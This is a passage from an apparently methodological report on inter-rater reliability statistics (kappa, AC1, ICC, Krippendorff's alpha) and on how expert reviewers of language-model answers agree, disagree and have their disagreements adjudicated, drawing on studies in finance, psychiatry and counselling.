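Suppose two reviewers accept or reject 100 answers and agree on 87 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen. In the skewed set nearly every answer passes, and in the balanced set about half do.

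| | Skewed set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| Only reviewer 1 accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Only reviewer 2 accepts | 6 | 6 |
| Chance agreement used by kappa | 0.844 | 0.500 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Chance agreement used by AC1 | 0.156 | 0.500 |
| AC1 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

In the skewed set, reviewer 1 accepts 92 answers and reviewer 2 accepts 91. Two people who accepted answers at those rates without reading them would agree 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09 = 84.4% of the time. The reviewers agree 87% of the time, which is only 2.6 percentage points higher out of a possible 15.6, so kappa is 0.16. For AC1, the average acceptance rate is 0.915, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.915 × 0.085 = 0.156, and AC1 is (0.87 − 0.156) / (1 − 0.156) = 0.85.

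Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It is common in expert review because most answers from a good model are acceptable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, encountered the paradox when two annotators gave most items the same rating, and relied on AC2 for those ratings. The paradox did not occur for another measure, where the annotators' counts were well spread out and linearly weighted kappa was 0.91.

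Pairwise comparisons with shuffled answers are less prone to this paradox because A and B each win about half the time, as in the balanced set. The paradox returns if researchers code the verdicts by source and one source nearly always wins, as in the Hannover study.

### Which figure to trust

The best argument for AC1 is that a measure of the reviewers shouldn't fall just because the answers got better. Suppose two reviewers each judge 93% of good answers and 93% of bad answers correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their expected results would almost exactly match the table's balanced set if 52 of the 100 answers were good, and its skewed set if 98 were. Kappa falls from 0.74 in the balanced set to 0.16 in the skewed set, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in both cases.

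The same calculation also shows why the low kappa is informative. In the skewed set, each reviewer rejects eight or nine answers, although only about two are bad. A rejected answer has only about a one in five chance of being bad, so a team that dropped every answer a reviewer rejected would mostly drop good ones. Kraemer and colleagues made the related point in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach when the items people rate are very similar. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts their view with Gwet's.

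*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that AC1 can be high even when reviewers agree as little as their acceptance rates allow. If two reviewers each accept 90% of answers and never reject the same one, they disagree on 20%, the maximum possible. AC1 is then 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. AC1 can also be high when the verdicts are unrelated. If the reviewers in the skewed set had accepted 92% and 91% of the answers at random, their AC1 would still have been about 0.82, only slightly below their actual 0.85.

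Gwet's example of the paradox has the same weakness. Two raters agreed on 118 of 125 cases (94.4%), and they rated all 118 positive. One rater found five negatives and the other found two, but none were the same cases. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd because the raters so clearly agree, but if their job was to find the negatives, a coefficient near zero is about right.

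Mathematical comparisons of the statistics have not settled the dispute, because the result depends on what counts as the true level of agreement. Gwet showed that AC1 has less bias than the alternatives, but Vach and Gerke object that he measured bias against a true value defined by AC1's own assumptions. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared the statistics on a million tables and also favoured AC1 over kappa. Its benchmark was the G index, which always sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories. That index is 0.74 for both columns above, so using it as the benchmark assumes that skew shouldn't matter.

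If the experts' job is to catch bad answers, the kappa of 0.16 is the more useful warning. A team that only wants to know how often a second reviewer would have given the same verdict can use the 87% agreement rate without either coefficient. AC1 is harder to interpret on its own, because an AC1 of 0.85 based on reviewers' skill looks much the same as one of 0.82 based on habit.

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting at least one other beside it, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterwards. They also suggest reporting agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. In the skewed set, this shows the problem more clearly than a coefficient does. The reviewers made 183 acceptances between them, of which 170 matched (93%), and 17 rejections, of which only four matched (24%).

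### Scores and panel averages

For numerical scores, such as quality from 1 to 5, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = *A* / (*A* + *S* + *E*)

Here *A* is the variance between answers, *S* is the variance due to some reviewers being more severe than others, and *E* is the remaining variance. This version measures absolute agreement. Leaving out *S* gives a measure of consistency, which is unaffected by differences in severity.

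Suppose one reviewer gives three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. Both reviewers put the answers in the same order with the same gaps, so the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is only 0.67, because the second reviewer always scores a point higher. An ordinary correlation would also be 1, because it doesn't reflect that difference.

Consistency is enough for ranking models if every reviewer scores every model, since a severe reviewer marks them all down equally. Absolute agreement matters when different reviewers score different models, or when answers have to reach a pass mark. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating the correlation for both, along with a simpler version for designs in which each answer has its own set of reviewers. If all three values are nearly equal, systematic differences in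 severity are probably small.

All these versions estimate the reliability of one reviewer's score. If the study uses the average of several reviewers, the average is more reliable, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. For a panel of *k* reviewers, *S* and *E* are each divided by *k*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from the reliability of a single reviewer, *r*:

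panel reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.27, 27% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects the answers and 73% is noise. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the noise to a third, about 24.3, so the reliability rises to 27 / (27 + 24.3) = 0.53. It would be 0.65 with five reviewers and 0.80 with about 11. Few studies can use that many when each judgement takes an hour.

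A published ICC may describe one reviewer's ratings or the panel's average, so readers should check which is reported. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, in which listeners judged recordings of acted emotion, the ICC was 0.751 for a single listener and 0.99 for the average of all listeners' ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an increase that large implies a panel of at least a couple of dozen people. Someone who saw only the 0.99 might wrongly conclude that one listener's ratings would be enough.

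The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If eleven analysts all prefer longer answers, averaging their scores will not remove the preference.

### Matching the statistic to the study

The table combines James's advice with the points above.

| What the reviewers produce | Suitable statistics | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or tie, from two reviewers | Kappa, or linearly weighted kappa to give half credit for ties | Whether the coding follows position or model |
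| Accept or reject, from two reviewers | Kappa with percent agreement, and AC1 as a check | Skewed verdicts |
| An ordered scale, from two reviewers | Weighted kappa | The choice of weights |
| Unordered categories, from three or more reviewers | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every answer |
| Any of these with missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, or AC1 and AC2 | Why the ratings are missing |
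| Numerical scores | ICC | One reviewer or panel mean, consistency or absolute agreement |

Alpha works despite missing ratings, but it can't correct for a pattern in them, such as reviewers skipping the hardest questions.

### When two out of three experts agree

Some studies report how often most of the panel agreed instead of how often pairs of reviewers did. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), from researchers mostly at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, shows how different the two can be. Seven biomedical experts assessed 24 research papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts read each paper and answered the same questions about it without seeing any language model's answers. (They were judging papers, not models,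 but the statistics work the same way.)

At least two of the three experts chose the same option in 310 of 336 multiple-choice cases (92.26%). Krippendorff's alpha for these answers was 0.34.

With few options, two out of three people will usually agree whatever they know. If there are two options, at least two of them must match. If three people choose at random among *q* options, the probability that at least two match is

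1 − (*q* − 1)(*q* − 2) / *q*²

Three people choosing at random would reach a two-thirds majority 78% of the time with three options and 63% of the time with four. Questions about a paper's relevance had three options. Questions about whether it met a criterion for causing cancer had four: met, refuted, uncertain or not examined. Chance agreement is higher if one option is much more popular than the rest. For example, if three people each picked the same one of four options 80% of the time, and otherwise chose at random among the other three, they would reach a two-thirds majority in 93% of cases without reading the paper.

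The researchers concluded that alpha did not reflect the broader trends in their data, because a single different response had a large effect on it. They replaced it with the average share of matching pairs, which does not correct for chance. When one expert on a panel of three dissents, two of the three pairs no longer match. That disagreement matters to a reader who has to rely on one expert and wants to know how often another would have answered differently. Menzner and Leidner also advise against switching statistics after seeing a low result.

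The kind of disagreement the researchers found gives them a better defence. Experts directly contradicted each other in only four of the 336 cases, where one said the evidence supported a cancer link and another said it refuted the link. An alpha for unordered categories counts such a contradiction the same as a disagreement between "uncertain" and "not examined".

Pairs of experts matched between about 64% and 81% of the time, based on the published quartiles. This is respectable but well short of 92%. It also affects how to read the paper's main finding, that GPT-5's responses were statistically indistinguishable from the experts', because such a result is easier to get when the experts differ more among themselves.

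### What counts as good agreement

Many papers use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale to describe their coefficient in words. It describes values up to 0.20 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and higher values as almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still recommended them as a guide. The Hannover study used stricter limits of 0.667 and 0.800, which come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Acceptable values vary with the method and the question.

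Vach and Gerke argue against applying the Landis-Koch labels to AC1, because AC1 tends to be much higher than kappa. In the skewed set above, agreement would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The labels can also differ in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

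ICC has its own scales, and papers sometimes misreport them. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li's guideline rates values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent. The study of Bangla speech attributes to Koo and Li a scale on which excellent starts at 0.75.

It makes sense to set the reliability threshold according to what the judgements are for. A reliability of 0.5 may be enough to rank two models over hundreds of answers, since much of the noise averages out, but it is far too low for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to show a patient.

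### Confidence intervals and repeat judgements

A coefficient based on 100 answers can be very imprecise. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about −0.12 to 0.45 in the skewed set and about 0.61 to 0.87 in the balanced one. The interval for the skewed set is wider because kappa there depends heavily on a few rejections. If the reviewers had both rejected five answers instead of two, and both accepted 82 instead of 85, they would still have agreed on 87, but kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.36.

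Even a correct interval usually reflects the uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of raters, as Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*. With only three reviewers, the choice of raters could be the larger source of error, since a different three might have agreed much more or much less.

Researchers should also check which variance formula their software uses. Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used formula for Fleiss' kappa, included in packages such as SPSS, is invalid for confidence intervals. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws a new sample from the study's answers, allowing repeats and keeping each answer's verdicts together, and sees how much the coefficient varies.

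None of these figures shows why reviewers disagree. To find out, researchers can have the same reviewer judge some answers twice, a method used with readers of joint scans in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*. Suppose two reviewers agree with each other on 87% of answers, and each agrees with their own earlier verdicts on 87% too. They may have no real difference of opinion, because two people with identical views who each slipped 7% of the time would produce the same figures (0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87). If each instead repeats 99% of their own verdicts, most of their disagreement is a real difference of opinion, and more careful reading won't remove it.

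The second round should come late enough for reviewers to have forgotten their first verdicts, and in a pairwise comparison the two answers should swap places. A reviewer who picks the answer labelled A both times has then reversed their verdict, perhaps because they favour whichever answer comes first. For scores, Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which ICC formula to use for repeated measurements, so papers should state which one they used.

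### Experts can agree and still be wrong

Reliability is how consistently reviewers judge, while validity is whether their judgements measure what they are supposed to. Suppose three tax advisers learned a rule that has since changed, and 10 of the 100 answers they review depend on that rule. If they make no other mistakes, they will agree on all 100 answers and every statistic in this section will be 1, but all three will be wrong about the same 10. Adding more advisers with the same training would make the result look more secure without correcting those errors.

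High agreement can also come from a task that is too simple. Reviewers who only have to check whether an investment answer mentions risk will agree almost perfectly, but their verdicts will show little about whether the advice is sound. James adds that biased guidelines can raise agreement, and that tight deadlines may too, by encouraging superficial judgements.

Two valuation experts may disagree about an answer for good reasons. Training them until they always agreed would make their ratings more reliable, but it might hide which questions are still open in the field.

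Experts with similar backgrounds may share blind spots, so James recommends reporting who the annotators were and how the researchers recruited and trained them. A team can also include some answers whose quality it knows from another source, such as a tax authority's published ruling. Reviewers who agree with each other but not with the ruling have probably made the same mistake.

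## How far experts agree in practice, and why they differ

In some studies, experts agree on nearly every judgement of language models' work, while in others they agree barely more than chance would predict. The difference comes partly from what the experts had to judge and partly from how much the answers varied in quality.

### Agreement in finance

Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, found almost no agreement among five annotators. The study used the business sections of 21 annual reports (10-K filings) from seven large US technology companies. Five models answered ten questions about each report, such as what the company's competitive position is, and the annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated separately for each model and quality, ranged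 from −0.07 to 0.13, and the single-rater ICCs covered nearly the same range.

Mohsin concludes that differences between raters outweighed differences between the texts. The raters disagreed about individual answers, but they were about equally harsh overall. Across all models and qualities, the most generous rater's average score was only 0.15 points above the strictest rater's.

This result is weaker evidence about financial experts than it seems, because the annotators the paper calls experts had backgrounds in engineering and language processing, not financial analysis. They may also have given each model one score per report instead of one per answer. There were 21 reports, and all but three of the 125 published averages are whole multiples of 1/21. If each coefficient is based on only 21 items, chance would often move it by about 0.07 in either direction.

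The annotators did agree about some differences between models. All five gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness and DeepSeek the highest, though one had DeepSeek tied with GPT-4. Mohsin's coefficients don't reflect this agreement because each covers the answers of a single model.

Detailed rubrics are one way to give experts a common standard. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used them for long financial research reports. Financial experts drafted a 100-point rubric for each task, typically with 12 to 16 criteria, and at least three other experts reviewed it. An LLM judge then scored the reports, so the experts' approval of a rubric doesn't show that they would agree on scores when using it.

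Experts agreed closely in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, which tests whether AI agents can build the spreadsheets that analysts use to value companies. Three experts checked 460 rubric judgements, each scored 0 (fail), 1 (pass) or 2 (excellent). A typical criterion is whether a revenue forecast follows from real economic drivers, with a description of what earns each score. The experts agreed on 89.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85.

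Analysts agree much less when they produce the numbers themselves. The same researchers took 65 companies that two or three professionals had valued independently, and marked one professional's spreadsheet using another's as the answer key. They compared up to nine quantities and counted those that matched within a set tolerance. The median score was 0.33. It was the same when both spreadsheets used data from the same year, so the age of the valuations does not explain the result.

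The risk-free rate, which analysts can largely look up, matched in 66% of pairs, while the discount rate, which converts future cash flows into today's money, matched in 13%. The median difference in discount rates was 1.47 percentage points. For a company whose cash flows grow by 2% a year for ever, raising the discount rate from 8% to 9.47% cuts the valuation by about a fifth. Two analysts could agree that the discount rate in a spreadsheet is properly justified and still choose very different rates themselves.

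### Psychiatrists, managers and counsellors

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5 without knowing which of four models had written each answer. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

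Single-rater reliability was still low, ranging from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer explains an AI's limits and advises when to seek professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. The pooled figure was 0.269, above the average of 0.208 for the eight qualities, probably because pooling also counts the psychiatrists' agreement that some qualities deserved higher scores than others. Psychiatrists don't always agree about real patients either. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, a diagnostic manual, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

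Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four of the eight qualities, but the confidence interval excluded zero only for boundaries (−0.203). Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. A constant difference in strictness can produce the same result. If one expert gives every answer a 2 and two others give every answer a 4, alpha is about −0.5, even though the experts don't rank the answers differently.

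The boundaries scores look much like this example. The psychiatrists' averages were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, and the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of the answers. The ICC for the same scores was slightly positive, so they tended to rise and fall together, though very weakly.

Experts disagreed more about some of the most dangerous situations. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by how far scores for the same answer typically fell from their average (the mean absolute deviation). This was 0.598 points for messages involving suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Messages about hallucinations had the highest figure, 0.602, so the abstract's claim that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm is slightly wrong.

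The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but comparing a category near the top of a list of ten with the one at the bottom makes a low p-value more likely. The gap was also only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Psychiatrists probably differ more about suicide risk than about ADHD, but these data don't show that the difference is large.

Managers agreed even less in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026). Sixteen practising managers read an AI's recommendations for ten business decisions. They scored each from 1 to 5 on whether it respected the stated constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it was justified and how easily a manager could act on it. The average rank correlation between two managers was 0.158, and individual pairs ranged from −0.24 to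 0.88. A likely reason is that the average scores for the four qualities were all between 4.45 and 4.66, so the managers had little basis for ranking one recommendation above another. Differences in severity can't explain the low agreement, because a rank correlation ignores how harshly each manager scores overall.

The average of all 16 managers' scores has a reliability of about 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula, much higher than that of any one manager's scores. The paper's LLM judge had a correlation of 0.715 with this average. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare this with the correlation of 0.158 between individual managers, but an average is easier to match than one person's scores. One manager's expected correlation with the average of the other 15 is about 0.34, which is still well below the judge's.

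Agreement was much higher in an earlier stage of the same study. Three management academics sorted 15 of the business problems by level of decision and identified the kinds of ambiguity that the researchers had planted in them. They agreed 82.2% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731.

In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), agreement varied greatly depending on the quality being rated. Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies that GPT-5.6 had written to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply comforted the person and 0.69 for how much it offered another way of seeing the situation, but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the person's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

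The researchers deliberately picked replies with both high and low endorsement, so a lack of variety doesn't easily explain the 0.40. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. But members of the public also agreed least about endorsement, which suggests that it is harder to judge. Their ICC was 0.08, compared with just under 0.3 for the other two qualities.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Scale | Agreement |
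|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin | 5 annotators | 1,050 answers about annual reports | Five qualities, 1–5 | Alpha −0.07 to 0.13 |
| *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* | 3 experts | 460 rubric cases | 0, 1 or 2 | 89.4%, kappa 0.85 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 mental health answers | Eight qualities, 1–5 | ICC 0.087 to 0.295, pooled 0.269 |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 16 managers | 10 business recommendations | Four qualities, 1–5 | Mean rank correlation 0.158 |
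| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 3 management academics | 15 business problems | Categories | 82.2%, Fleiss' kappa 0.731 |
| Chi and colleagues | 2 clinically trained annotators | 60 emotional support replies | Three qualities, 0–4 | Weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |

### Do experts agree more on narrow questions?

In the table, experts seem to agree more on narrow, checkable questions than on broad ones about quality. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because some statistics correct for chance or penalise severe disagreements more heavily, and others don't. The 71% in GDPval and the 74% to 77% in Real-POCQi come from comparisons between answers, so they are on a different scale from the rest.

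The coefficients also depend on how much the answers vary. Suppose reviewers' noise has a variance of 0.5. If the variance between answers is 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the same reviewers judge similar answers with a variance of 0.1, and take the same care, the ICC falls to 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17. The managers and Mohsin's annotators both gave mostly high scores. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, by contrast, the share of judgement criteria that an AI agent passed ranged from 21% to 78%, so the experts probably saw plenty of work that was clearly good or clearly bad.

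Comparing qualities within a study avoids most of these problems, because the same people judge the same answers on the same scale. Chi and colleagues' results fit the pattern fairly well. A comforting sentence is usually easy to recognise, but a phrase such as "that sounds so unfair" could express sympathy or pass judgement on someone who isn't there to reply.

The analysts' valuations also fit, but less closely than the 66% and 13% suggest. Analysts calculate the discount rate from several other estimates, so small differences in those estimates can add up. The result also depends on the tolerances. With tolerances three times as wide, the discount rate matched in 56% of pairs and next year's revenue in 60%. Under the original tolerances, the tax rate matched in only 32% of pairs and future revenue in 47%, although the tax rate is easier to look up.

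Other results go against the pattern. In Mohsin's study, the average alpha was 0.04 for factual accuracy and 0.03 for conciseness, although accuracy should have been among the easiest qualities to check because the answers were supposed to rely only on a supplied passage. The psychiatrists agreed less about whether an answer was correct (0.204) than about whether it showed active listening (0.295). They agreed least about boundaries, although anyone can check whether an answer contains a disclaimer.

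A criterion therefore needs clear scoring rules as well as a narrow topic, and the rubric for boundaries lacked them. It assigned a 2 to an answer that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 to one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so two careful psychiatrists could reasonably score it differently.

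### Telling the causes apart

A low agreement coefficient doesn't show why experts disagreed. They may have been careless, understood a criterion differently, or used different parts of the scale. They may also have different specialties or hold different views about good practice. Each cause would produce a different pattern in the data.

Careless reviewers would often contradict themselves if they rated the same answers twice, but the psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so their study has no direct measure of carelessness. Each gave 2,880 scores, enough to tire anyone, but their disagreement about boundaries was too regular to come from random slips. Among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, Expert C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where Expert A gave a 4.

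That regularity alone doesn't rule out carelessness, since a bored reviewer might also click 2 every time. The interviews held after the ratings are more helpful. Expert C reported giving high scores only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer not to claim to be therapy and to suggest professional help.

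Researchers could test how much of this disagreement came from an unclear criterion by splitting the criterion into two questions: whether the answer identifies itself as an AI, and whether it recommends professional help where needed. Experts A and C would probably agree on both. If they still disagreed about whether an answer needs the disclaimer, they would be disagreeing on principle, and clearer wording wouldn't resolve that.

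When experts disagree because information is missing, the cause can be mistaken for an unclear criterion. The psychiatrists saw one short message, often without the details they would have about a patient, such as age, history or support at home. Expert B pointed out that reviewers have to imagine the person who will read the answer, and may each imagine someone different. Researchers could test this by adding a few lines about the user to some of the messages. If agreement rises, the experts had been assuming different things about the user.

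A generally severe reviewer gives low scores for everything. The psychiatrists' averages show something more complicated.

| Average score | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = no foreseeable harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

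Expert C was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm. Jafari and colleagues' rubric gives a 5 to an answer with no foreseeable harm, so unless C used the scale backwards, C considered the answers safe but inadequate. They instead interpret C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the answers than the other experts did.

Researchers can correct for a reviewer's strictness statistically, but this can hide a disagreement worth knowing about. A rough calculation from the published averages and coefficients suggests that differences in strictness account for about 70% of the variance in the boundaries scores. Removing them would raise the reliability from 0.087 to about 0.3. But Reviewer C's strictness on boundaries came from a belief about what an AI owes its users, so the correction would remove the effect of that belief from the results.

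If specialty matters, experts should agree more within their specialty than across specialties. Testing this requires at least two reviewers from each specialty. Expert A is a child and adolescent psychiatrist, B treats adults, and C trained in both. They also have 4, 13 and 8 years of experience and use different kinds of therapy. With only one reviewer of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of a specialty from the habits of an individual.

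Chi and colleagues' two annotators agreed much more closely about comfort than the psychiatrists did about empathy, which might be because the annotators trained in the same counselling programme. But the two studies also used different answers and scales, and Chi and colleagues averaged three related scores for each quality, which usually reduces noise.

A halo effect may also have influenced some of the scores. Expert B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, although an answer's warmth doesn't determine whether it states its limits clearly. The correlation was 0.40 for Expert A. It was only 0.05 for Expert C, which is unsurprising because C's boundaries scores hardly varied.

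### Are the differences matters of principle?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different, equally legitimate views of good care. In the interviews, Expert A said they looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another.

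The case is convincing for boundaries, because Expert C's rule is specific enough for someone else to apply and explains why C gave nearly every answer the same low score. Expert A's rule would plausibly lead to much higher scores for the same answers. Neither rule is unreasonable, since regular reminders may stop users from mistaking a chatbot for a therapist but may also put off someone who has nobody else to talk to.

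The explanation is weaker for the other qualities. According to the paper, Expert A's focus on safety led to high scores because answers that avoided active harm generally passed. But a psychiatrist who looks for harm first could just as easily be expected to find more of it and give lower scores. A saw more potential harm than C and less than B, whose stated priority was keeping people engaged. The interviews took place after the ratings, and the researchers analysed the interviews specifically to explain the statistical patterns, which makes it easier to find an explanation that fits.

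Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, give another reason to be careful with experts' accounts of their own judgement. Nine experts, three from language processing research and six from the IT industry, scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They then described their criteria and explained their scores for a few examples. The researchers adapted a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert, and counted how often it gave exactly the same score as the expert.

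Giving the model the experts' stated criteria usually made it less accurate, which suggests that the criteria did not capture how the experts really scored. Compared with a version given only the expert's professional background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. It fell by about 3 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 13 points. When the model had both the criteria and the worked examples, accuracy was also lower than with background alone for seven experts.

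Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. They also acknowledge that the written criteria may be rationalisations, since the experts wrote them after scoring. A third possibility is that a better model would have made better use of the same criteria. The model matched the experts' scores only 20% to 39% of the time even in the background-only version, and the researchers adapted it with a technique designed mainly for changing facts.

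Their results suggest where stated criteria are most likely to fall short. The model matched experts more easily on qualities that depend directly on the proposal's content than on those that need outside knowledge or a value judgement. Experts can check whether a proposal gives details of how a product would work by reading it, but they may know different things about the size of its market. Sharing a market report with them might resolve that difference, but a disagreement about how much risk a new product should take would probably remain.

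A stronger test of principled disagreement would start by asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate any answers, as Jafari and colleagues recommend. Researchers could then give each statement to another qualified person, who would use it to score new answers. If a colleague using Expert C's rules reproduced C's scores but not Expert A's, the two experts would have different standards that other people can understand and apply. If the colleague could not reproduce C's scores, C's standards might be tacit, or C might be applying them inconsistently. Having C score some of the answers again a few weeks later would help to show which.

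## Settling disagreements and checking the experts themselves

When experts disagree about an answer, researchers usually still want one final label for it. Adjudication is the procedure that produces this label, and different procedures can produce different labels from the same verdicts.

### Majority vote

Several experts judge an answer separately, and the most common verdict becomes the label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build datasets, describes majority voting as easy to do and hard for more complex methods to beat, and also notes that it treats all voters as equally reliable. Some teams instead weight votes by expertise or require more than a bare majority.

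A stricter agreement threshold may have less effect than it appears to. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions, experts voted on whether selected questions needed any change. A decision required at least three votes and two-thirds agreement. Three people answering yes or no always reach two-thirds agreement, so the agreement threshold only matters when more people vote.

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was or why anyone dissented. This is a problem when errors are hard to spot, because the dissenter may be the only reviewer who noticed one. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Individual reviewers found only about a fifth of the errors that the study eventually accepted. If three reviewers each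 have an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one notices it 49% of the time, but a majority notices it only 10% of the time.

A majority vote helps if each reviewer notices more than half of the errors. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes. Their majority vote identified 88.1% of the moderate or worse cases, more than individual specialists did, but the rest emerged only when the specialists resolved their disagreements. Majority voting therefore suits quick judgements that most experts get right. For rare or subtle errors, rechecking an answer after even a single objection is safer.

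Majority labels can also contradict each other. Suppose an investment answer passes only if its facts are right and its advice suits the client. One expert accepts both, another accepts only the facts, and a third accepts only the advice. The experts have then judged two to one that the facts are right, two to one that the advice is suitable, and two to one that the answer fails.

### A third expert

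A cheaper version of the three-way majority vote has two experts judge every answer and a third judge only the answers on which they differ. If the first two agree on 71 of 100 answers, the team needs 229 judgements instead of 300. As long as the third expert judges without seeing the earlier verdicts, the labels are the same as in the full vote, because two matching votes decide the result. If the options are A, B and tie, all three experts may choose differently, so the team needs a rule for such cases.

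The team loses the third expert's opinion on everything the first two agreed about, including mistakes they share. This gap can be large. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 also looked for errors and flagged 389 sections of text in which the human reviewers had found none. These made up nearly half of the 834 sections sent for adjudication, and the adjudicators found errors in most of the 834. Sending the third expert a random sample of agreed verdicts would help reveal shared mistakes.

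Some teams show the third expert the earlier reviewers' comments, which can point out something the expert would have missed but can also mislead. Cecil and Freedman used two kinds of adjudicator, both of whom read such comments. Medical experts upheld 87% of the errors the first reviewers had reported, while fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, upheld 75%. The medical experts may have understood clinical details that the fact-checkers missed, or persuasive comments may have influenced them more.

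The final label also depends on who the third expert is. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Someone had already disputed most of these sections, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary text. The method works best for large numbers of short judgements, where an occasional odd ruling matters little.

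### Discussion until the experts agree

In a discussion, experts first judge separately and then explain their verdicts to each other until they settle on one. In a recent example from finance, *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could build a trading strategy for a simulated investor who reveals preferences only when asked. The agents had to find their own market data and test the strategy on past prices. None of the 150 sessions passed, which raised the question of whether the agents or the benchmark had failed.

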